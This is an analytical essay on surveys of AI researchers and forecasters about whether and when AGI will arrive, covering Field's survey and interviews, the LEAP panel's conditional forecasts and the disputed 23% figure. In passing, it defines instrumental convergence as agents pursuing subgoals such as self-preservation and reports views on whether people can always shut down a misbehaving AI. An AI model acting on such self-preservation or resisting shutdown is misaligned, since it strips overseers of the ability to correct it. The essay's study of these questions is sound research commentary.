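A breakthrough is hard to plan for. A developer that knows a model needs ten times more compute can estimate the cost and the date, but it can't do that for an idea nobody has had. The essay *Continual Learning* makes this argument about long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. It cites an attempt by Hendrycks and colleagues to score AI systems against human abilities, in which the systems get zero for some of the most basic ones. Researchers can extrapolate from a rising score but not from one that has stayed at zero. On this view, the need for a breakthrough is a real limit for as long as it lasts, which could be decades, because more money and bigger data centres won't remove it.

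The opposing case is that the need for a breakthrough reflects what researchers know at the time, not a limit on what can be built. Someone could have said in 2016 that the methods of the day would never produce a fluent general-purpose chatbot. They might well have been right, but that would not have helped predict whether one would be built, because researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Nearly every technology needed a breakthrough before someone invented it, so if that counts as a limit, the word no longer distinguishes what can't be done from what nobody has done yet.

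The opposing case is stronger on whether superhuman AI is possible. A missing idea is a limit of current methods. It is evidence for a blocking limit only if there is some reason to think that the idea doesn't exist or that nobody will find it, and neither poll asked for such a reason. *Continual Learning* makes the stronger case on timing. Someone who believes that AGI needs an unknown discovery should give a wide range of dates. The 19 or more respondents who still expected AGI within five years were either confident that the discovery was close or using "fundamental breakthrough" loosely. A score of zero is also weaker evidence of a long delay than it looks, because it provides no trend from which to predict either four years or forty.

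### Are reasoning models a "current approach"?

Since the AAAI survey, developers have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and act as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. The resulting systems have done much better on many benchmarks. Whether this counts against the view of the 76% depends on whether this kind of training was part of the "current approach" of early 2025.

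There is a good case that later progress came from methods that were already current at the time of the AAAI survey. The AAAI panel knew about all the main ingredients. Its chapter on reasoning mentions research on "large reasoning models" and cites a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training one with reinforcement learning. Its chapter on factual accuracy describes prompting a model to work in steps and check its own conclusions. Its chapter on agents, dated late 2024, notes a rapid increase in start-ups hoping to sell them. The models are still large neural networks, and much of the later progress came from applying more compute to known techniques.

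But the panel treated reasoning models as research aimed at the weaknesses of existing systems, which suggests that it saw them as a possible remedy rather than as part of the problem. They also don't fit the conventional sense of scaling, since a model can improve at reasoning without getting larger. If reasoning agents reached AGI, a respondent who had ticked "unlikely" while thinking of ever bigger models trained on ever more text could fairly claim to have been right, but so could a respondent who had ticked "likely".

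So there is no clear way to settle the AAAI question, and the word "current" makes answers from different years harder to compare. When Cybernews asked about current methods in October 2026, the phrase covered another eighteen months of inventions. Researchers could doubt current methods every year until AGI arrived, and might be right each time about the methods they had in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 experts a similar question, which has the same problem.

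A better question would specify the methods. Respondents could give the probability that AGI will come from a neural network trained on text, images and video, then the probability if developers add reinforcement learning and tools, and then the probability if developers can use any method. The differences between the answers would show how much each respondent thinks each addition matters.

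## Who sees obstacles: a survey of 111 experts and interviews with 25 researchers

Answers about limits also depend on who gives them. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, attendees of the AGI conferences were much more confident than the most cited authors that machines would far surpass people. Severin Field has since led two studies of such differences. In his survey, AI safety researchers had more confidence in existing methods than academics or industry staff did. In his interviews, most staff at the leading AI companies saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both studies are small, and neither can establish why the groups differ.

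### Field's survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 PhD students in machine learning, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where he was a fellow.

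He defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average rating for four of the statements.

| Statement | Agree (everyone) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
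|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Between 37% and 73% of respondents disagreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI. The 73% who did not agree could include undecided respondents, but the average rating across all respondents was 2.54. The 73% must therefore have averaged about 2 or lower, which means at least half of them disagreed.

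This fits the AAAI survey, in which 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI, though the wording differs. Field's statement should have been easier to accept, because "existing paradigms" covers more than scaling and "can produce" is a weaker claim than "will produce". But his AGI has to outdo the best scientists in the world, which is harder than matching a competent professional. None of the nine statements was about whether a different paradigm might succeed. In a free-text answer, one respondent wrote that neural techniques could never produce AGI, which does not rule out another approach.

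The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a date with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 could agree or disagree, depending on how much she cares about 2080. The overlap with another statement also shows that agreement is a poor guide to when respondents expect AGI. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an attack by people using weaker systems.

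### Seven safety researchers

Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be ten people out of 111, but the averages are probably based on fewer. His percentages for the four occupational groups fit a total of 86 people, with eight in safety, and only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. The safety researchers' average ratings are all exact sevenths (3.57 is 25 divided by 7), so they probably come from seven people. The industry averages are all fourteenths, which would fit 14 people.

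With only seven people, one answer can change the average a lot. If one of those who agreed about existing paradigms had strongly disagreed instead, the average would have fallen from 3.57 to 3.14 or less, close to neutral. Still, the gap between safety researchers and academics is about two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this small), so it probably isn't due to chance alone. The 0.11-point gap between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

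The calculation assumes that the seven formed their opinions independently, but most of them came through one fellowship. They may have read the same papers, had the same mentors and argued with one another. Their answers are good evidence of what people around that fellowship thought, but much weaker evidence of what safety researchers elsewhere thought.

### Does familiarity explain the difference?

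Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and among academics the figure was 70%. For scalable oversight, the figures were 58% and 63%. (The abstract says that only 21% had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

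Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the relationship is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. These results are also mostly about danger and control, and learning about instrumental convergence need not teach a person anything about whether neural networks will stall.

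In a small experiment that bears on his explanation, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, among them an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI and a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents then rated the statements again, and their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't encountered the arguments. But five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for months of study, so the experiment can't rule the idea out.

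At least three explanations fit the safety researchers' answers. Studying safety may have persuaded them that AGI is within reach of existing methods. They may have already believed this and gone into safety because of it. Or the fellowship may have preferred applicants who took the prospect seriously. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to survey applicants before the fellowship began, then survey them again a year or two later and compare those who got in with those who narrowly missed out.

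A sceptic could also argue that familiarity works the other way, and that academics doubt existing paradigms because they understand them better. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning ideas, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields (a way of modelling how variables depend on one another). The evidence from the same seven people supports either explanation equally well.

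### Four constraints from the interviews

In interviews, researchers can say which obstacle they have in mind. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

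The 25 interviewees were not typical AI researchers. Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal connections and recommendations. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but these methods were still unlikely to reach academics who find the whole subject silly.

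Sixteen of the interviews covered technical constraints on automating AI research. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on several of the same constraints. Its co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic and prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Compute came up most often, in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more spending would solve, and others thought that physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed, and the main uncertainty is how large an experiment has to be. Extra automated researchers would help little if testing an idea for a huge model meant training another huge model, but much more if small experiments reliably predicted what works at full size. Developers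 can already extrapolate from very small models for some purposes, but nobody has shown how widely this method works.

Researchers in five interviews raised data as a possible limit. One, at a frontier company, saw no limit "other than maybe data", which they thought would determine how far self-improvement could go. Chan and colleagues also expect internet data to run short, but in mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this shortage by training models on their own attempts that pass an automatic check. Biology has no such quick check, because cell cultures take time to grow. A shortage of data could therefore leave AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others, which would not count as superhuman AI as most surveys define it.

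The third constraint was the level of ability a system needs before it can start improving itself, which the interviewers call the bootstrapping level. One researcher at a frontier company thought a model reaches this level when it can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models couldn't do until fairly recently. The researcher expected that human time would then stop holding back progress. Sceptics thought a self-improving system would get stuck in a local optimum, a design that no small change makes better, and would need a fundamental breakthrough to get out.

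The last constraint was judgement. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with them to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said this difficulty might last because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptional ideas.

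This constraint looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But these results don't address the student's argument, which was about exceptional ideas. Picking the better of two ordinary ideas is different from recognising a revolutionary one, and workshops accept many modest papers.

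Field and colleagues do not list falling returns to research, the centre of Thorstad's case, among the main constraints, but Chan and colleagues put them first. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research (the ratio λ/β in Ord's model), which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If the ratio is above 1, fully automated research would keep speeding up. At the estimated values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out the constraints that the interviewees named.

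### Few participants rejected self-improvement

Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere Field and colleagues write that all but one acknowledged the possibility, without reconciling the two counts. Sixteen expressed doubts about *explosive* growth on technical grounds, so at least 14 doubted an explosion without clearly rejecting self-improvement. One frontier-company researcher expected gradual change and thought people wrongly pictured self-improvement as something that would one day switch on.

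Researchers in different workplaces differed in how clear they thought the path was. Field and colleagues placed participants on a scale from a clear path, through major obstacles, to unknown unknowns. Frontier-company staff mostly fell at the clear end, while academics were spread along the scale, with several seeing major obstacles. One of the exceptions was a professor who described AI research largely as a huge search through possible settings and designs, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

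The way the researchers sorted the answers makes the contrast less reliable. Field alone devised the themes after reading the transcripts, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed with him. The team had the AI model Claude classify each transcript for the figures that compare groups. The example prompt in their appendix, for a different question, includes the type of organisation where the participant worked. If the prompt for this question did too, Claude could have classified an ambiguous answer from a company researcher as more optimistic than the same answer from a professor. Rerunning the classification with the workplace hidden would be an easy way to check this.

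The two groups differ in seniority as well as employer. All seven company participants were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students.

### Why might companies and universities disagree?

A former frontier-company researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience. People inside the companies remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments at the time for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". That record is a good reason to be wary of the next such argument, though the next one could still be right.

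If experience alone explained the difference, people who had left the companies should think much like those who stayed. The four who had left held mixed views, but that is a small sample, some may have left because they disagreed, and two-year-old experience in this field is out of date.

Outsiders can now get some of this experience themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026), an academic who works on AI and game theory, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could in its current environment. From that one request it trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that built it. Conitzer concludes that AI can already carry out many of the steps, but that this doesn't establish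 that it can come up with radically new ideas. He also recalls a 2017 conference where academics, industry people and futurists fell into distinct camps, and finds people much harder to sort today. If access to capable systems changes minds, we would expect the camps to blur as access spread.

Company staff also have the advantage of private information, which may include the results of unpublished experiments and the performance of unreleased models. Chan and colleagues say that much of the data needed to judge an intelligence explosion exists only inside the companies, including how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The companies choose which figures to publish. Private information could justify more confidence, but not all of it does. For example, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can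 complete in hours or days. The staff's advantage may also grow, since half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

Some of the more sceptical interviewees suspected that frontier companies have an incentive to describe a clear path to automated research, because it appeals to investors. A start-up founder described these companies as needing to raise another $20 billion every year. Conitzer agrees that scepticism is healthy when companies may soon sell shares at very high valuations, but he doubts that any company would advertise how much damage its product could do. Many employees who warn of the risks seem sincere to him. He gives the example of Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon was presumably not protecting his salary when he resigned from Anthropic and said, then and since, that both companies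 were racing toward self-improving superintelligence.

Other evidence suggests that a commercial job doesn't by itself make people confident about AGI. Industry staff in Field's survey doubted existing paradigms as much as academics did. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies to a summer 2024 survey, the one in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to name hype as their greatest concern (7% against 4%), and the large sample makes this small difference easier to trust. However, neither survey separates frontier companies, where the financial incentive is strongest, from the rest of industry.

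O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it. Of those who replied, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. They don't break this answer down by workplace, which would have been the best available test of the gap on a large sample. (As in the earlier polls, a person who disagreed need not believe in a technical limit.)

Academics have their own incentives to be sceptical. One PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at a frontier company believed that academics feared for their funding. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Conitzer traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. For decades,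 researchers learned to expect methods to work less well than people hoped. He points out that some approaches have lately worked much better than expected, so expecting disappointment can now mislead researchers too.

An idea from the sociology of technology predicts the opposite gap. People closest to a technology see its problems, so they should be less certain about it than people one step removed. O'Donovan and colleagues believe that their survey supports this idea. Field's interviews don't fit it well, since the people nearest to frontier models most often saw a clear path. The two can be reconciled if closeness makes people doubtful about how well today's system works but hopeful about the next one.

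Caution may also vary between countries. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there mostly don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies care about applications. This is one person's impression, and it contrasts with the 2016 ESPAI results, in which researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI decades sooner than those who had studied in North America. A researcher can expect HLMI soon and still doubt an explosion, but the difference is a reason not to treat "Asian researchers" as either optimists or sceptics.

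The last explanation is self-selection. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to work there. People who come to doubt the project have a reason to leave, which could explain the mixed views of former staff. This explanation has the best support, because a similar gap existed when most of the other explanations could hardly have applied. In 2012–13, people at the AGI conferences had no frontier models to observe and no prospect of raising billions, yet they were far more confident than the most cited authors. They had come to those conferences because they already took general AI seriously. Experience, inside information and money may all have widened the gap since. To find out by how much, researchers would need to question people when they join a frontier company and again two years later, and follow those who leave.

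### What each group is qualified to judge

Researchers at frontier companies are best placed to judge whether current methods will run into trouble in the next year or two, because they know which experiments have worked at full scale and which problems recur. Their view of the compute constraint deserves particular weight, since it depends on results that few outsiders can reproduce. But they have no special knowledge of what would happen after several rounds of self-improvement, which nobody has observed.

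Academics work on a much wider range of methods, including some that no company is pursuing, so they are better placed to judge whether another approach might succeed where current methods fail. But academics are a varied group. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that AI researchers are typically experts in one branch of AI. A computer vision expert knows more than the public about whether language models can plan experiments, but perhaps not much more than a researcher in any other branch.

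Safety researchers are experts in how a very capable system might behave and whether people could control it, so their views on what superhuman AI would do are worth hearing. But the average answer of 3.57 from seven of them on whether existing methods can build it should count for no more than the answers of seven other people with similar technical experience.

Some of the constraints belong to other disciplines. Economists study falling returns and bottlenecks, and physicists and chip engineers know what limits computing hardware. People who study AI's effects on society may be better at judging whether governments would restrict it. In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. Including them might change the answers about what happens after HLMI more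 than those about technical obstacles before it.

Predicting dates takes yet another skill, forecasting, which people can practise and be scored on. Grace and colleagues write that researchers are well placed to make educated guesses about AI's future because they are familiar with AI and its past, but that their expertise is in AI research. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records, may be good at forecasting without knowing much about neural networks.

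## A forecasting panel that separates whether from when

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and score predictions, has asked experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI. In spring 2026 it asked them whether AGI would exist before 2100 and, separately, when it would arrive if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if so. ESPAI's date questions don't let respondents state their doubt about whether AGI will arrive separately from their estimate of when. However, the remaining 20% covers much more than the chance of a technical limit.

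### Who sits on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they recruited the panel, known as LEAP. They wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they looked for highly cited AI researchers, contributors to leading models, economists who study technology, and staff at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists.

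More than half of these experts are therefore economists or policy specialists, who are less well placed than ESPAI's respondents to judge whether neural networks will stall. But the four groups gave similar forecasts, so the mix may matter less than it seems. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on every forecast that clearly measured AI progress. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is compatible with the gap Field and colleagues found between frontier companies and universities, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The early questions were also mostly about benchmarks, adoption and investment.

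The panel has two comparison groups, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site. The members of the public mostly come from the institute's earlier studies.

| Group | People in the first three surveys | Pay per survey | Median time spent |
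|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background information and, where possible, past figures. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing and can win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations, whereas ESPAI pays people the same however carefully they answer. But a prize is a much better incentive for a forecast about next year than for one about 2099, which few panelists will live to see scored. The institute hopes to address this by checking whether the people who do best on short-term questions hold different views about the long term.

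Low participation is a problem here too. The institute's sampling lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people took part, about 7%. (Most of the other 59 experts probably joined through recommendations.) People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from advanced AI seriously, made up 14% of the original target group but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, their main results barely changed. As with ESPAI, this weighting corrects only for characteristics the researchers could observe.

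LEAP's biggest advantage over earlier surveys is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who replied can't explain these shifts, though it could explain part of any change between ESPAI waves.

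### What counts as AGI

The AGI question was part of LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The website AIMultiple reports a sample of 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. The first two figures, which total 257, may be slightly low, because the institute counts 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both this survey and the first one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

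1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025, so workers who later improve with the help of AI don't raise the bar.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

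(A footnote in the same article describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is stricter.)

This is close to superhuman AI. The best tenth of professionals might still beat the system, but it would outdo nearly everyone at nearly all intellectual work. That standard is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's typical worker. ESPAI's HLMI is harder still to reach in most respects, because it includes physical work, covers every task and has to be cheaper than people.

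The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The forecasts of when this will happen assume that it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, although they usually expect slightly less progress than the experts.

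### From a conditional date to an overall one

A forecaster who holds both expert medians does not think AGI is 50% likely by 2050. She thinks it is 50% likely by 2050 *if it arrives this century*, and she gives that an 80% chance. For any year $t$ before 2100,

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Her overall chance for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

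| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% she gives for 2050 and the 75% she gives for 2065. If she spreads the probability evenly over those fifteen years, the date is about 2057.

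The adjustment depends heavily on the first answer. Someone who gave AGI a 95% chance before 2100, with the same conditional dates, would reach 50% overall in about 2052. Someone who gave it 60% would reach 50% overall only when the conditional chance reached 83%, some time after 2065. Someone who gave it less than 50% would have no such date this century. All of them could truthfully report a median year of 2050, so readers can't tell from that year whether a person expects AGI at all.

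The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast without saying that the date assumes AGI arrives this century. A reader who remembers only the heading will have a date about seven years too early for our forecaster.

ESPAI's 2024 respondents put HLMI at 2042 and full automation of labor at 2098, and LEAP's date of 2057 falls between the two. LEAP's date is oddly later than the one for HLMI, even though its definition is easier to meet in most respects. Different people answered, and ESPAI's fitted curves always rise toward certainty, which makes some of its dates earlier. The word "occupation" in LEAP's definition may also have pushed its date later, as it may have in ESPAI's question about full automation.

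Conditional questions are useful beyond timelines because they show what people disagree about. Two economists might predict very different growth rates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and the growth rates alone would not show which. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these disagreements and found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI.

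### Why the group's medians can't be multiplied

The calculation works for one person who holds both views, but not strictly for the panel, because the median answers to "whether" and "when" may come from different experts.

Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. They also estimate the chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 at all, and their answers are 90%, 50% and 20%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But each forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2050 depends on who gave which answer, as two possible pairings show.

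| Chance before 2100 | Pairing A: by 2050, if so | Pairing A: overall by 2050 | Pairing B: by 2050, if so | Pairing B: overall by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 6% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **16%** | **50%** | **48%** |

The published medians would be identical in both cases, but the median forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 16% in one and 48% in the other. So 2057 is a reasonable guide to what the headline figures mean for one person, but it isn't the panel's forecast. The institute has everyone's pairs of answers, so it could easily calculate that forecast by multiplying each panelist's probabilities and then taking the median.

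The conditional median also gives the date from a panelist who sees a 5% chance of AGI this century as much weight as the date from one who is nearly certain of it. Both have to say when AGI would arrive, but the first may have given little thought to a future she doesn't expect.

### What the other 20% contains

Anyone who answers 80% leaves a 20% chance that most panelists will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The reason could be a technical limit, but it could also be a ban, a catastrophe or a later arrival, as with the 25% left over in Müller and Bostrom's poll. A system could also be capable enough and still not meet LEAP's definition. A company might keep it for internal use, as many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected, so it would not be commercially available. Or it might cost ten times as much as the people it outperforms.

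The panelists might also disagree about whether a real system meets the definition, which requires it to excel in *every* non-physical occupation. A panelist who thinks the system falls short as a psychotherapist or a diplomat could reasonably say AGI doesn't exist yet, even if the system outperforms nine in ten professionals in all the others.

Still, a forecaster who gives that 20% can't give much more than a 20% chance to a limit that stops AI short of this definition without contradicting herself, unless she expects most panelists to announce AGI by mistake. Half of the experts gave 80% or more, so at least half seem to think such a limit is unlikely. These forecasts don't cover a higher limit, which might let machines match a very good professional but stop them from going far beyond the best.

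The same survey asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. That question is more relevant to limits, but the institute left the answers out of its published highlights. Even a clear answer would cover only the next fourteen years, and an obstacle that blocks AGI until 2040 might not block it permanently.

### Questions that the panel itself will settle

Official figures or company reports will settle many of LEAP's questions, such as how much of America's electricity AI will use in 2030, but no statistical office will record that AGI exists. To get forecasts it can score, the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel will say, a method called intersubjective resolution. The institute used a simpler version in a 2022 tournament, which asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave about a 75% chance that he would by 2100.

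The advantage is that a forecaster can't escape a bad prediction by redefining AGI. The disadvantage is that she has to forecast both the technology and her colleagues' opinion of it. For a careful forecaster,

$$P(\text{panel says yes}) = P(\text{AGI})\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{AGI}) + P(\text{no AGI})\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no AGI})$$

Suppose she is 90% sure AGI will exist before 2100. She thinks that if it does, there is an 85% chance most panelists will agree in time, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance they will wrongly say it does. Her answer should be 77%, although her own probability is 90%.

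The dates also refer to when the panel will agree that a system qualifies, which may not be when one first does. The panel might take years to accept a system that qualifies, or might be persuaded by an impressive one that doesn't. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys, so an answer about 2050 concerns a panel that may have entirely different members or no longer exist.

LEAP has also used this method for obstacles. In its first survey, it asked panelists to name AI's cognitive limitations. In the second, they forecast what share of the panel would call each of seven common answers a serious limitation at the end of 2030. The list included shallow reasoning, a lack of long-term memory, and a limited ability to generalise. The forecasts could show which weaknesses people expect to last for five years, though these could still disappear later.

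### The disputed 23%

LEAP's first survey asked about the end of 2030 in the same way. Panelists read three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by then. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that does basic research tasks and writes mediocre fiction. In the "rapid" one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030.

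The average expert answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for the "moderate" scenario. When Murphy and colleagues first published the results on 10 November 2025, they reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. Their summary also presented the 28% as the chance that AI would plateau close to its current level. Some announcements didn't even mention that the scenarios were judged by closest match.

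Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, two panelists would both write 30% if one were 51% sure that 30% of their colleagues would choose "slow" and the other were 99% sure.

Scoring makes this worse, because a forecaster's best answer can differ from her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance of being the best match, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it is and 20% if it isn't. The institute penalises the squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, which is 36%. If it penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

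The published figure of 23% does little to narrow down the probability of rapid progress. The table treats it as one person's expected share and gives the probability it implies under different assumptions about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is the best match | Share choosing it if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
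| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A forecaster can treat the share and the probability as interchangeable only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right, as in the top row. But unanimity is hard to expect when the panelists already disagree sharply. One wrote of the same question that the "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged", while others thought recent progress made it plausible.

Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster who took part later admitted that he had misinterpreted the question. The researchers made a similar mistake in a footnote to their paper, which describes the question as one about probability. Nobody can now tell how many panelists misread it this way, but if most did and gave their own probabilities, the original report of a 23% chance was closer to what they meant than the corrected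 version.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and its online announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers still defend the question. They wanted one they could score, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. They also argue that asking about colleagues is useful in itself, because a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still sensibly forecast what everyone else will say.

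The critics would rather ask each person for her own probability, even though nobody can score it, and then ask how the panel would vote. This seems clearly better, because people who consult such surveys mostly want to know her view of AI, and they can't separate it from her view of the panel if they only have her forecast of the vote.

The two sides also disagree about the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this was so ambitious for 2030 that calling it "slow" would push people toward faster forecasts. The researchers replied that "best match" also covers a world with less progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The 28% is a poor measure of how many experts expect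 AI progress to stall, because people who expect a complete halt and people who expect useful household robots would both predict votes for "slow".

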